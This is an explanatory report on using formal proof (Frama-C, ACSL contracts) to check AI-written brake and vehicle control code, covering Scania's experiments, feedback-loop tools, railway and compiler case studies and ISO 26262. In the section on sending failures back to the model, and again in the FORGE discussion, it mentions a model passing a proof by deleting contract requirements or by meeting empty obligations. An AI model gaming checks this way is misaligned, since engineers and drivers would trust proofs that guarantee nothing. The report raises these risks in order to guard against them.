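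The finished proof for requirement 2 supports the claim that the repaired module turns on a fault report only if it has commanded the motor to clamp in each of the 200 preceding cycles, whatever inputs it receives and however long it runs.

The claim depends on several assumptions. The variables must have their stated values at start-up, and no other code may overwrite them. Each call must finish before the next begins. The 200 cycles amount to two seconds only if the scheduler runs each cycle on time. WP and the solver must be free of errors that affect the result, and the compiler and processor must execute the C code correctly. The engineers must also set up WP correctly. If they name `brake_step` as the program's entry point, WP by default assumes that all variables still have their start-up values, so it checks only the first cycle and the faulty module passes. The proof also takes `tight`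 as given, so it cannot show that the motor current reliably indicated a clamped brake.

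## AI-written vehicle code checked by proof

The closest evidence on whether AI-written brake code can be proved correct comes from the truck maker Scania. Since 2024, researchers there have run three sets of experiments in which language models write control modules for trucks and a verification tool tries to prove the code correct. People write the contracts that state the requirements, so a model cannot make its task easier by weakening them. Scania has never published the modules' original code, so the models cannot have memorized it in training.

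### Three modules in 2024

In the first experiment, Patil and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo to write three modules. One warns of low steering fluid, one switches on the brake lights, and one starts a backup system when the power steering fails. The models received up to three descriptions of each module: a sentence about its purpose, a list of 5 to 17 detailed requirements, and a set of ACSL formulas derived from those requirements. The team tried all seven combinations of these descriptions for each module and took one program from each model per combination, for a total of 42 programs.

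All 21 of GPT-4-turbo's programs compiled, compared with 14 of GPT-3.5's. The table shows how many proof obligations Frama-C proved for GPT-4-turbo's programs. The totals vary because they depend on both the code and the contract.

| Description given to GPT-4-turbo | Steering fluid | Brake lights | Power steering backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 5 of 23 | 13 of 26 | 3 of 8 |
| Detailed requirements | 23 of 29 | 39 of 40 | 8 of 8 |
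| Sentence and requirements | 23 of 29 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| ACSL formulas | 33 of 33 | 41 of 50 | 6 of 18 |
| Formulas and sentence | 24 of 29 | 41 of 52 | 8 of 8 |
| Formulas and requirements | 18 of 25 | 39 of 40 | 8 of 8 |
| All three | 23 of 29 | 40 of 52 | 8 of 8 |

Frama-C fully proved 12 of the 42 programs, seven written by GPT-4-turbo and five by GPT-3.5. All five GPT-3.5 programs were for the power steering backup, the smallest module. Each module had at least one fully proved program, although Patil and colleagues mention only two modules in their conclusion.

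A one-sentence prompt was never enough. For example, a request to switch on the brake lights when the driver brakes omits the supply voltage and the truck's operating state, so the model had to guess how to handle them. Detailed requirements helped a lot, but adding the formulas did not help consistently, and the only fully proved brake light program came from a prompt without them. Each cell in the table describes a single program, and the team had set the models' randomness fairly high, so a second attempt could have changed the ranking.

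Two of GPT-4-turbo's brake light programs met 39 of 40 obligations, but the unproved one could concern the situation in which the lights have to come on.

The team also simplified the task by using ordinary variables in place of the table of values that Scania's modules share. It replaced the contracts' ghost variables with ordinary ones too, because the models tended to misuse ghost variables. A program that passed would therefore have needed more work before it could run in a truck.

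Five of GPT-4-turbo's programs for the power steering backup were fully proved to meet the same contract, but a comparison tool could show that they were equivalent only within three separate groups. Patil and colleagues concluded that the contract allowed more than one interpretation, although the tool can fail to recognize equivalent programs if their structures differ too much.

### 2,400 programs in 2025

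In *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification*, Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with ten models. They used four kinds of prompt, with or without a worked example and with or without an instruction to reason step by step. The models wrote 800 programs for each of three safety-critical modules. For one module, 540 of the 800 programs passed the proof, but only 59 and 46 passed for the other two.

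A success rate of 46 in 800, or about 6 percent, can still be useful for a safety-critical module because an automatic proof lets engineers discard the failures with little effort. If the attempts were independent, 50 of them would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one program that passes.

Engineers could not safely rely on tests in the same way. Suppose that the other 754 programs were all faulty, and that a test suite missed one faulty program in 100. The tests would accept the 46 good programs and seven or eight faulty ones, so about one in seven accepted programs would be faulty. That share would be higher for harder modules. Requiring a sound proof excludes every program that breaks the contract, however many attempts the model makes.

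The programs often followed Scania's other coding requirements too. When they did not, they typically read or wrote a signal more than once in a cycle, or made a variable visible to more of the program than necessary. Reading a signal twice can matter because another part of the system may change the value between reads. One line of a parking brake module might then read the ignition as on and the next line read it as off.

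### Gearbox and steering fluid in 2026

The third study used two modules with their connections to the rest of the ECU intact. One was the steering fluid module again, and the other blocks two valves in an electric vehicle's gearbox when operating the gearbox could make the engine run too fast, which can be fatal. Amilon and colleagues checked that each program compiled, that Frama-C could prove that it met its contract and had no run-time errors, and that Cppcheck found no violations of MISRA C. They also used their own tool, VerNFR, to check how each module interacts with others. VerNFR can detect, for example, a call to a forbidden function, which a program could make without breaking its contract.

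| Module | Author | Compiles | Contract | MISRA C | VerNFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | Scania's engineers | yes | proved | six violations | passed |
| Gearbox | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two runs | yes | proved | passed | passed |
| Gearbox | GPT-4o | yes | proved | failed | passed |
| Steering fluid | Scania's engineers | yes | proved | violations only in included files | passed |
| Steering fluid | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two runs | yes | timed out | failed | passed |
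| Steering fluid | GPT-4o | yes | timed out | failed | passed |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each of the two gearbox programs in under two minutes, and both passed every check. The engineers' version failed one check because it broke two MISRA C rules six times in total. Four of the violations were missing braces around the body of a conditional statement, and two were assignments between mismatched types. Amilon and colleagues believe that Scania's own version of the rules permits such violations, so Sonnet's better score doesn't show that its code is safer.

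These runs are too few to show how reliable either model is. Two successes in two attempts are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 22 percent. Amilon and colleagues also selected the six AI-written programs, which they considered representative, from experiments they call preliminary.

### What a timeout means

A timeout means the solver neither proved the obligation nor found values that make it false, so it does not indicate an error in the code or the contract. In the Scania study, the solver had two seconds for each obligation, and Frama-C had ten minutes for the whole program. Initial experiments had suggested two seconds was enough for correct programs, but a correct program with a different structure can produce harder formulas.

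*AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives an example from an encryption program. One of its functions fills 16 bytes of memory, and a contract has to state which bytes the function may change. When an AI-written contract described them as one block of 16, Frama-C proved the statement at once. Another contract's description of the same bytes as four smaller pieces was also correct, but the solver timed out.

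The steering fluid programs could still contain real errors. Amilon and colleagues list the requirements in ordinary language among the models' inputs, but not the ACSL contract. They found those requirements so poor that they had to study the engineers' code to understand some of them. The models did not have that code, so they may have misinterpreted the requirements. Length alone does not explain the timeouts. Sonnet's versions were about twice as long as the engineers' 88 lines, but GPT-4o's had only 83 lines and also timed out.

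An engineer could give the prover more time, examine the unproved obligations, or use a bounded model checker to search for a sequence of inputs that breaks the contract. Until one of these gives an answer, a carmaker that requires proof would have to reject the programs.

### Sending failures back to the model

A failed proof usually shows which obligation failed, and a model can use this to correct its code. The feedback loop works like the one Nouri and colleagues built around a simulator, except that the compiler and the verifier supply the error reports. For the faulty parking brake module in the previous section, Frama-C would report that it could not prove `count == driven`. The model could then add the missing line `count = 0;` to the cancellation branch. The model could also remove the failure by deleting the requirement from the contract, so the loop must not let it edit the contract.

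*VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) describes such a loop for C. The tool first has a model write ten programs. If none passes the proof, it picks one that passed the most unit tests and sends it back with the error messages to get ten new versions. It repeats this up to ten times. On 15 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, GPT-3.5-turbo solved nine at the first attempt and four more after feedback, three of them in the first round of corrections.

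Much of this gain may have come from writing more programs. When the tool asked for 100 programs per problem and gave no feedback, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 12 problems. Better models also helped: GPT-4o solved 14 with the loop, and Llama-3.1-70B solved all 15. GPT-3.5-turbo solved eight problems when it received only the ACSL formulas, but 13 when it received a description in ordinary language, with or without the formulas.

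These problems are much easier than brake control. The solutions contain no loops and have a median length of nine lines. Each calculates an answer from its current inputs and stores nothing between calls. The fault in the parking brake module depended on a counter left over from an earlier attempt, so it could not occur in such a program.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested controllers that keep a state. Their system, FORGE, published in June, used Claude Opus 4.8 to write Java programs for a small ground robot, the safety controller of an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for gas leaks. The programs had between 221 and 618 lines and up to 81 requirements. In all 15 runs with feedback, the code passed every check after two or three rounds, while none of the 30 single attempts passed.

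The comparison with single attempts exaggerates the difference. Eleven of the 30 programs did not compile, and ten more had a name that clashed with a reserved word, which has a fixed meaning in a formal language. Any second attempt might correct these slips. In a more informative experiment, the model could again revise its code, but saw only errors from compiling and translating it, not the proof results. All 15 runs ended with a program that failed at least one proof tool.

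FORGE translates the Java code into formal models and checks those with three tools, rather than proving the code directly. Dafny checks a contract for each change of state, FDR4 looks for situations in which the controller gets stuck or loops internally forever, and Isabelle proves general properties of the states. The tools find different errors. In one version of the gas robot's controller, the final state had no operation. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this, and only Isabelle's proof failed.

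Nobody has proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the Java code, so an error in the translator could hide an error in the program. FORGE also derives Dafny's contracts from the Java code itself. If the model wrote the wrong safety distance into the code, the same distance could appear in the contract, and the proof would succeed. A separate check finds requirements that are not linked to any code, but it cannot show whether the linked code implements a requirement correctly. FORGE would need a new translator to check brake software in C.

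The team also found that an early version of FORGE generated some obligations that were always true, so a program could pass at the first attempt with nothing to prove. Wei and colleagues rewrote these obligations and added a check for empty ones. A carmaker that automates the loop would need a similar check, because a pass from an empty proof looks the same as a pass from a real one.

### When AI also writes the contract

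Writing contracts takes most of the human work, so several groups have tried to automate that too. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has models write both the C code and its ACSL contract from a plain-language description. It starts with five versions, combines the better ones, and revises the results using Frama-C's messages. On a set of 56 small tasks, at best 90 percent of its programs passed, compared with 44 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro without feedback. On 12 tasks described only by what the function should do, AutoICE reached 88 percent with DeepSeek-R1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed only about ten calls per task.

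Some of that 90 percent may not do what the description asked for, because Frama-C checks only that the code and the contract agree, and here the same model wrote both. A model can repeat a mistake from its code in the contract, just as it can in its tests, and the proof will still succeed. The contract can also be too weak to show that the code is right. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an AI-written contract for a function that adds two numbers. The contract's only requirement for the result is that the function return either 0 (success) or −1 (failure). Frama-C proved the contract in full, although it doesn't require the sum to be correct.

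A second contract for the same function, from an existing tool called Preguss, had a less obvious gap. The function adds two numbers from a list by copying the first to an address that the caller supplies, then adding the second to it. If the caller supplies the address of the second number, the copy overwrites that number. With 3 and 5 in the list, the function then calculates 3 + 3 and stores 6 instead of 8. The contract did not forbid such a call, and Frama-C proved the contract in full.

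AutoFraming is designed to fill such gaps. It first analyses the program to find which memory a function may change, what the new values depend on, and which memory areas must not overlap. A language model then writes the rest of the contract, and AutoFraming rejects any version that weakens the conditions from the analysis. On 84 functions from existing C programs, it produced error-free memory conditions for 78 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 77 with GPT-5.2. Preguss did so for 28, even though Frama-C proved 94 percent of the obligations in its contracts. A high share of proved obligations is therefore weak evidence that a contract is complete.

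In brake software, such conditions could show that a module never overwrites another module's data. But AutoFraming derives its contracts from existing code, so they describe what the code does, whether or not it is correct. Given the faulty parking brake module, a model might write a contract stating that cancelling leaves `count` unchanged. Frama-C would prove it, and the fault would become part of the specification.

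AI-written proofs are less worrying. *LLM Assisted Synthesis of High Assurance C Programs* (2025) describes SynVer, which uses one model to write C programs and a second to help write proofs for Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof. If the second model makes a mistake, Rocq rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. AI-written proofs could help when an automatic solver times out, because a model can break the argument into smaller steps. Engineers can leave the code and the proof to AI as long as they check the contract themselves.

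### What a proof costs

Amilon and colleagues spent two weeks on each module, or nearly an hour per line of the steering fluid code. They spent about one day describing the interface with other modules and most of the rest on the functional contract. The work took this long even though the team could reuse parts of earlier contracts and consult the engineers' code when a requirement was unclear. A carmaker that asks a model for an entirely new module would have no such contracts or code to work from.

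Two weeks of work is not much for a safety-critical product. At an assumed 100 euros an hour, it costs 8,000 euros, or about 70 cents for each of the 11,469 cars in Volvo's 2025 brake recall. But a complete brake controller is much larger. If it consisted of 50 modules of this size, writing the contracts would take more than two person-years, and few companies have many engineers who can do it.

The effort of formal verification seems easier to justify when the code changes often. Engineers write the contract once, and a successful proof of a module this size then takes only seconds. If a model rewrites a module whose requirements haven't changed, they can rerun the same proof. Frequent rewriting is therefore a much smaller problem for evidence from proof than for evidence from test hours, which each rewrite invalidates.

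Patil and colleagues ask whether making a specification complete takes more work than a company saves by letting a model write the code. The steering fluid module's contract is longer than its code, so checking the contract may take an engineer as much work as reading the code. But the contract remains valid for later versions, and an error gets through only if it is in both the code and the contract. This second advantage largely disappears if a model drafts the contract from the code.

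A carmaker could also save work by proving only the requirements whose violation would be dangerous. For example, "Never release the parking brake with the ignition off" takes one line of ACSL once the contract has names for the ignition and the motor command. A program that never released the brake would satisfy this line, but the first ordinary test would expose it. Tests are good at finding faults that appear in everyday use, so the carmaker can reserve proof for rare and dangerous ones.

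The two-week figure may be too low for other parts of a brake system. Scania's researchers describe modules that turn lights, warnings, valves and a backup system on and off. Software for blended braking has to calculate a continuously changing force, and clamping a parking brake depends on friction and temperature. Contracts for these functions would need numerical limits that engineers can justify from measurements, and the Scania experiments don't show how long that would take.

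## How proved software has fared, and what a proof leaves unchecked

Engineers have used proved software for decades, mostly in railways. Its record shows which faults can remain after a proof succeeds.

### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

When the driverless Line 14 opened in 1998, its safety software kept the trains apart by limiting how far each one could go. The manufacturer, Matra Transport International, developed this software with the B method. Engineers who use B start with a short mathematical model of what the software must guarantee, then add detail in steps. At each step they prove that the more detailed model keeps the guarantees of the previous one. The last model is simple enough for a tool to translate into program code.

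The operator, RATP, already knew that mathematical checks could find unsafe behaviour in finished software. It had become worried about more than 60,000 lines of new, conventionally written safety software for the RER A, a suburban railway. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that engineers modelled the finished code mathematically and found about 20 unsafe scenarios. They corrected these before the software went into service in 1989.

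The B models for Line 14 ran to about 115,000 lines and produced 27,800 proof obligations. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that Matra proved them all. The resulting code and its data came to 150,000 lines. Matra skipped the usual unit and integration tests and tested only complete functions.

Automatic provers complete most of the proofs in such projects. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* describes a later project with 43,610 proof obligations, where engineers had to guide the prover by hand for only 3.3 percent, which took 4.6 person-months. It also lists 55 person-months of work for New York's Canarsie subway line, including nine for proof and 28 for writing the requirements in mathematical form.

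Promoters of B often point out that nobody found a bug in Line 14's software, in testing or in service, after the proof was complete. In *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), CLEARSY, which sells the tool that Matra used, quotes an RATP manager who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

RATP's own checks complicate this account. Its engineers ran more than 5,000 tests during development, independently of Matra. Boulanger and Gallardo report that these checks produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety software. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release. Both accounts can be true, because some anomalies may have appeared before the proofs were complete and others may have come from the specifications. Boulanger and Gallardo do not break the anomalies down by cause.

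The data describing the track and the trains caused more trouble. Matra's proofs assumed that these data had certain properties. RATP checked the generated data by working backwards to the original description of the line, and this step alone exposed "a great many errors". A proved parking brake module likewise depends on settings such as the current at which the motor should stop, which may differ between car models.

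Line 14's good service record is only limited evidence of a low failure rate. RATP replaced the line's automatic control system in 2024, after about 25 years. A computer that ran 20 hours a day for that long without a dangerous failure would have run for 182,500 hours. That would show, at 99 percent confidence, only that it fails dangerously less than once in about 40,000 hours. To support a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 2,500 such computers would have to run for 25 years without a dangerous failure. Most of the confidence in Line 14 therefore has to come from the proof and from RATP's checks.

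### A proved compiler and proved distributed systems

A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. The developers of CompCert, a compiler for C, proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program does. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with random valid programs from a tool called Csmith, and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

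Earlier versions of CompCert had errors too, but in parts that its proof did not cover. The proof did cover the middle section, which optimizes the program, and there the team found none of the bugs they had found in all the other compilers. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the study as saying that, by early 2011, about six processor-years of testing had found no case where the version then in development produced wrong code.

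Csmith did later find cases where CompCert stopped with an internal error. A reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, apparently from a CompCert developer, mentions several. The proof covers the machine code CompCert produces but doesn't guarantee that it can compile every program, so these errors don't contradict it. They may delay the engineers, but they don't put faulty code in a car.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three proved systems that coordinate data across several computers. Some could crash a server or return wrong results. The team found none in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Eleven were in unproved code that connected the proved parts to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification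 tools.

### Wrong and incomplete specifications

The parking brake module proved earlier has a dangerous gap in its specification. Requirement 3 keeps the motor off after full clamping until the driver asks for release. But brake discs shrink as they cool, so if the driver parks on a slope after a long descent, the clamping force can fall over the next few minutes and the car may roll. Real parking brakes can tighten a second time to prevent this, but the proof guarantees that the example module never will.

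Written requirements also leave out what everyone in a company already knows. Amilon and colleagues found that Scania's requirements relied on unstated conventions, for example about the status field that accompanies each value in the shared table. A wheel speed of zero with the status "invalid" could mean that the sensor has failed. If neither the requirements nor the contract mentions the status, a proved program may treat a moving truck as stationary.

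A contract can be correct but specify too little. Patil and colleagues could not show that any AI-written program was equivalent to Scania's original code, not even those that Frama-C had fully proved. This doesn't show that the proved programs were wrong, because the contracts did not describe everything the original did, and the AI-written programs changed variables that the original did not have. But a manufacturer could not replace the original with one of them and assume that the truck would behave as before.

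The five proved programs for the power steering backup show the same problem more directly, because they fell into three groups that behaved differently. Similarly, a parking brake contract might require the motor to clamp when the driver pulls the switch and open when the driver pushes it, but not cover a damaged switch that sends both signals. Given both signals, one program might clamp, another release, and a third do nothing. All three would pass the proof, but only the one that releases would let a parked car roll away.

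Contracts often forbid dangerous actions without requiring useful ones. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 174 controllers for a simulated steel mill that rolls slabs thinner in several passes. A solver proved three safety properties for all of them, including that they never make a slab too thin. Yet the best controller got stuck in five of 42 unfamiliar situations. In one, the slab still had to be thinned by 3.400015 millimetres, just over the 3.4 allowed in a single pass, so the controller did not start its finishing pass. It requested a pass of 0.5 millimetres, which was too small for the mill to carry out, and repeated the request until the simulation ended. A one-line requirement to keep making progress would have exposed the fault. The equivalent in a parking brake would be a module that never clamps too hard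 but sometimes fails to finish clamping.

### When AI writes the specification

If one model writes both the specification and the code, it can misread the intention once and repeat the mistake in both. Suppose the plain-language requirement is "apply the parking brake automatically once the car has stopped". The model reads "stopped" as "the wheels are not turning" and writes this postcondition:

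```c
ensures wheel_speed == 0 ==> \result == CLAMP;
```

It then writes code that does this, and Frama-C proves that the code does. But if the driver brakes hard on ice and all four wheels lock, their speed is zero while the car is still sliding, so the parking brake clamps the rear wheels. When the driver releases the brake pedal to regain control, the rear wheels stay locked and the car can spin.

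Checking that the proof succeeded will not reveal the mistake, but the contract is short and easy to read, so an engineer who knows about locked wheels might notice it there.

*Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) surveys many attempts to use software to turn plain-language requirements into formal ones. Req2Spec, a language-processing tool, converted 71 percent of a set of automotive requirements from Bosch. SpecGen, which has a language model revise its specifications after feedback from a verifier, succeeded on 279 of 384 programs.

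Models do better when they have less to specify. Beg and colleagues report 89 percent correctness for a tool that writes individual assertions about hardware designs, whereas models often need several attempts or outside correction to write complete contracts. In one study, contracts for Java programs looked right to readers but often failed verification. Such failures are inconvenient but visible. A wrong contract that passes is more dangerous, and it still raises any success rate based on passing a verifier.

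*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 studies published between 2022 and April 2026 and finds that language models generally write formal notation well but have trouble getting the meaning right. Many of the studies used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so current models probably do better. In one study, GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at turning plans into formal models. A current model's training may also have covered locked wheels, and the model could point out the ambiguity if an engineer asked. But it cannot take account of a company's unwritten conventions unless someone supplies them.

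### Checking the specification

The obvious remedy is for people to review every specification. In experiments by Beg and colleagues, at least one researcher with expertise in formal methods checked whether each AI-written ACSL specification was complete and matched the intended behaviour. For brake software, someone who knows brakes should also review the specifications, because an expert in logic may not know that discs shrink as they cool.

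Having different authors write the specification and the code also helps. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a study by Wu and Lee, who recommend that developers first write their own list of required properties and then ask a model what they have missed. This order keeps the model's interpretation from influencing the developers' list. Since 2010, RATP's engineers have proved safety properties of suppliers' software independently of the suppliers' own checks, and Bonvoisin reports that this reveals unexpected unsafe scenarios. Separate authors can still make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, especially if they work from the same ambiguous sentence.

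Engineers can also test a specification without running the brake software. They write down concrete cases with the right response to each, then check whether the contract requires that response. For example, the case "all wheels locked, car sliding, do not clamp" would contradict the postcondition above. The cases should come from recalls, accident reports and mechanics as well as from the requirements.

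Engineers can also test a contract by deliberately damaging the code and checking whether the proof still succeeds. For example, they could delete the line `ended = false;` from the parking brake module. If the contract doesn't require `!ended` after a release, Frama-C still proves the damaged module, which shows that the contract is incomplete. A tool could make hundreds of such changes automatically, but some would not affect the module's behaviour, so an engineer would have to look at each changed version that Frama-C still proves.

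The Scania result suggests that engineers could also have a model write several programs for one contract, keep those that pass the proof, and search for inputs on which they behave differently. Each difference is a behavior that the contract doesn't specify, and a person can then decide what the software should do. This check will not reveal a misreading that all the programs share.

### Motors, sensors and memory

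A proof covers the software's commands but not the clamping force the driver needs. The parking brake module uses the motor current to determine when the brake is tight. If the software stops the motor at the current that gives 20 kilonewtons in a new brake, the same current will give only 15 kilonewtons once wear has lowered the brake's efficiency from 80 to 60 percent, even though the module still meets its contract.

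A part that binds, as in Ford's park module, can have an even larger effect, because the motor may reach its limit on electrical current before the pads touch the disc. The steel mill experiment shows the same gap between commands and forces. The best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, although its three safety properties were proved. Those properties limited how much the controller could reduce the slab's thickness, but not the force this required.

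A proved module can also fail because of a faulty sensor. If the current sensor sticks at a high reading, `tight` is true from the first call. The example module then records that clamping has finished, never starts the motor and reports no fault, yet it still meets all four of its requirements. The engineers could add a requirement that the module report a fault if `tight` becomes true within, say, the first 20 cycles, and then prove that the module meets it. A proof can therefore cover sensor faults, but only those that somebody has specified.

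Errors in memory are harder to cover, because the proof assumes that only the program changes its variables. Suppose electrical interference flips `ended` from false to true halfway through clamping. On the next call, the module leaves the motor off and reports no fault, even though the brake is only half clamped. To detect hardware errors like this on Line 14, Matra ran the proved software on a processor that attached check codes to its data.

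### Timing and other modules

Patil and colleagues note that Scania's modules run one step at a time when engineers study them separately, but the whole system does not. Suppose a hill-hold module keeps a car still with hydraulic pressure, and releases that pressure as soon as it has sent the parking brake module a request to clamp. The parking brake module needs 0.8 seconds to clamp fully. Each module meets its own contract, but on a 10 percent slope a car with no brakes would roll about 30 centimetres in that time, which is enough to hit someone standing behind it.

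To prevent this, the hill-hold module's contract must require it to keep the pressure until the parking brake reports that it is tight. Somebody has to read both contracts together to notice that this requirement is missing. RATP had a similar concern about control systems that combine equipment from different suppliers. Expert reviewers had written some of the safety constraints without documenting their reasons, so a later supplier might misinterpret them. According to Bonvoisin, RATP therefore decided to model the whole system mathematically.

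Frama-C also assumes that outside functions meet their contracts. If a contract states that reading a signal always returns the latest value, but the function sometimes returns an old one, a proof that relies on the contract can succeed even though the brake responds too late. VerNFR, a tool by Amilon and colleagues, catches some faults between modules but does not yet check whether a module calls outside functions in the right order.

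### Compilers and proof tools

Engineers who use Frama-C prove the C program, but the brake runs machine code. If a compiler wrongly removed the line `count = 0;` from the cancellation branch as unnecessary, the cold-morning fault would return even though the C code was correct. Csmith's results show that ordinary compilers make such mistakes. These mistakes may be rarer in short modules without loops, which give the compiler less to rearrange. Carmakers can use CompCert, or run their tests on the same machine code they install in the car.

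Proof tools have bugs too. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) points out that random programs can also expose errors in static analysers. Siboni and colleagues found a serious error in their own checker. When it could not translate some code, it sometimes kept an outdated value. It therefore "proved" that 63 controllers followed a rule about how each reduction should depend on the slab's thickness, although at least one of them breaks the rule. After the correction, the tool could not prove the rule for any of the 174 controllers.

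A simple precaution is to give the proof tool programs that should fail. A team could keep the faulty parking brake module, which lacks `count = 0;`, and run it through Frama-C after every update to the tool or its settings. If the module passes, something is wrong with the tool or its setup. Using a second solver also helps, unless the error is in the part that translates the code for both.

### What a proof still removes

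A proof leaves so many gaps that a carmaker could reasonably ask whether it is worth two weeks of work per module. It may even do harm if managers see the word "proved" and cut the road tests.

But testing has the same largest gap as proof. A test's expected result and the contract both come from the requirements, so an error in the requirements carries over into both. Tests on real cars do cover some of what a proof leaves out. An afternoon of parking with hot brakes on a steep hill would expose the cooling problem, but it would be unlikely to expose the faulty counter, which a proof finds every time.

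A sound proof rules out one class of error, code that breaks its contract. This seems to work in practice, since determined searches found no bugs in CompCert's middle section or the proved protocols. Such errors are probably common in AI-written code, since most of the programs in Scania's 2025 experiment did not pass the proof. As models get better at coding, fewer programs will break their contracts, and misread requirements will probably account for a larger share of the remaining faults.

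The gaps also limit how much confidence a proof can justify. Suppose engineers are 95 percent sure that the contract rules out every dangerous behaviour, and 99.9 percent sure that the compiler and the proof tools made no relevant mistake. If these doubts are independent, a successful proof lets them be about 94.9 percent sure that the software has no dangerous fault. Perfect tools would raise this only to 95 percent. Halving the doubt about the contract would raise it to 97.4 percent, so the engineers should work on the contract next.

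## What safety standards ask of AI-written code

ISO 26262 and its counterparts in aviation and industry require engineers to trace code back to the hazards it could cause, check it with methods suited to the level of danger, and justify their trust in the tools they used. None of these standards requires a mathematical proof of control software. The requirements are the same whoever wrote the code, but some are harder to meet when a language model wrote it.

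### From a hazard to a line of code

Work under ISO 26262 begins with a hazard analysis that assigns each hazard an ASIL. According to Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook from a company that sells a code generator, engineers must rate the system without its planned safety measures. The exposure rating doesn't depend on how often the software fails. A carmaker therefore can't lower the ASIL by arguing that its language model rarely makes mistakes, and using a language model doesn't raise it.

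The engineers then turn the hazard into requirements that become more detailed at each step. For a parking brake, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazardous event | The brake releases by itself while the car is parked on a slope |
| Safety goal | The car must not roll away because of an unintended release |
| Functional safety requirement | The brake releases only if the ignition is on and the driver asks |
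| Technical safety requirement | The ECU checks the ignition and switch signals before it powers the motor |
| Software safety requirement | The module never commands `OPEN` if the ignition signal is off or invalid |

Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the one above it, unless the engineers split it between independent parts.

Once the code is written, engineers verify each unit, combine the units and test the result on the real hardware. They need evidence that the code does what it should and has no unwanted functions, such as a workshop mode that a language model added unasked. They must also check the settings that vary between car models, where GM's 2025 pickup fault lay. AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, points out that they must also estimate an upper limit for execution time. A module that runs every 10 milliseconds but sometimes takes 12 can respond too late even if its outputs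 are right.

Traceability means recording links between requirements, code and tests, so that an engineer can start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from the code and find its requirement. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, which maps the company's development process to the standard, shows how much this involves. Each requirement has to be unambiguous, feasible, verifiable and necessary, and the set has to be complete and free of contradictions. A language model can produce a full table of links in seconds, but somebody still has to check them, because a comment that names a requirement above a line of code doesn't show that the line fulfils it.

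### How strongly ISO 26262 recommends proof

ISO 26262 gives most methods a grade of "highly recommended" (++), "recommended" (+) or no recommendation (o). Synopsys, another seller of analysis tools, reproduces the grades for 14 methods of verifying a software unit, and the table below shows seven of them.

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through (informal review) | ++ | + | o | o |
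| Inspection (formal review) | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection tests | + | + | + | ++ |

ISO 26262 never requires formal verification. Even at ASIL D, the standard gives it only the weaker recommendation. The methods in this table are alternatives, so a company can choose a suitable combination and comply without formal verification if it can defend its choice. AbsInt gives the same grades for checking the software's architecture, where an earlier edition also recommended formal verification only at ASIL C and D.

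These grades come from the edition of the standard (ISO, 2018) that ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. They may change. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions expected a third edition in 2027, with updates for AI. Following the standard is voluntary, but LDRA's *ISO 26262* describes its acceptance as very widespread, so a carmaker that ignored it would have to justify that choice after an accident.

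Although the standard doesn't demand proof, a company can use proof to save other work. NVIDIA's process uses SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. Engineers write as many requirements as they can as contracts, and a tool called GNATprove checks the code against them. They don't write unit tests for requirements that the tool has proved. For the rest, the process requires statement coverage at ASIL A, statement and decision coverage at B and C, and MC/DC at D. If tests miss part of an ASIL D unit, the engineers have to close the gap with a proof or fault injection tests, not just explain it.

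If a carmaker did the same for brakes, it would have fewer tests to write, which would offset part of the two weeks that Scania's researchers spent on each contract. NVIDIA still has people check that the contracts are correct and complete, and a brake would still need tests with real motors and hot discs. NVIDIA's process is also designed for handwritten code, so a company that used a language model would have to justify that change.

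### Aviation and industrial machinery

Aircraft makers follow DO-178C, which sorts software into levels A to E by the consequences of a failure. Level A covers software whose failure could cause a crash. It has 71 objectives, including tests for every requirement and full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A supplement, DO-333, explains how a proof can meet some of these objectives instead of reviews or tests, but it doesn't require proofs. A manufacturer that uses a proof has to show that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold, and still has to run some tests on the real computer. Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs for the A380 even before DO-333 existed.

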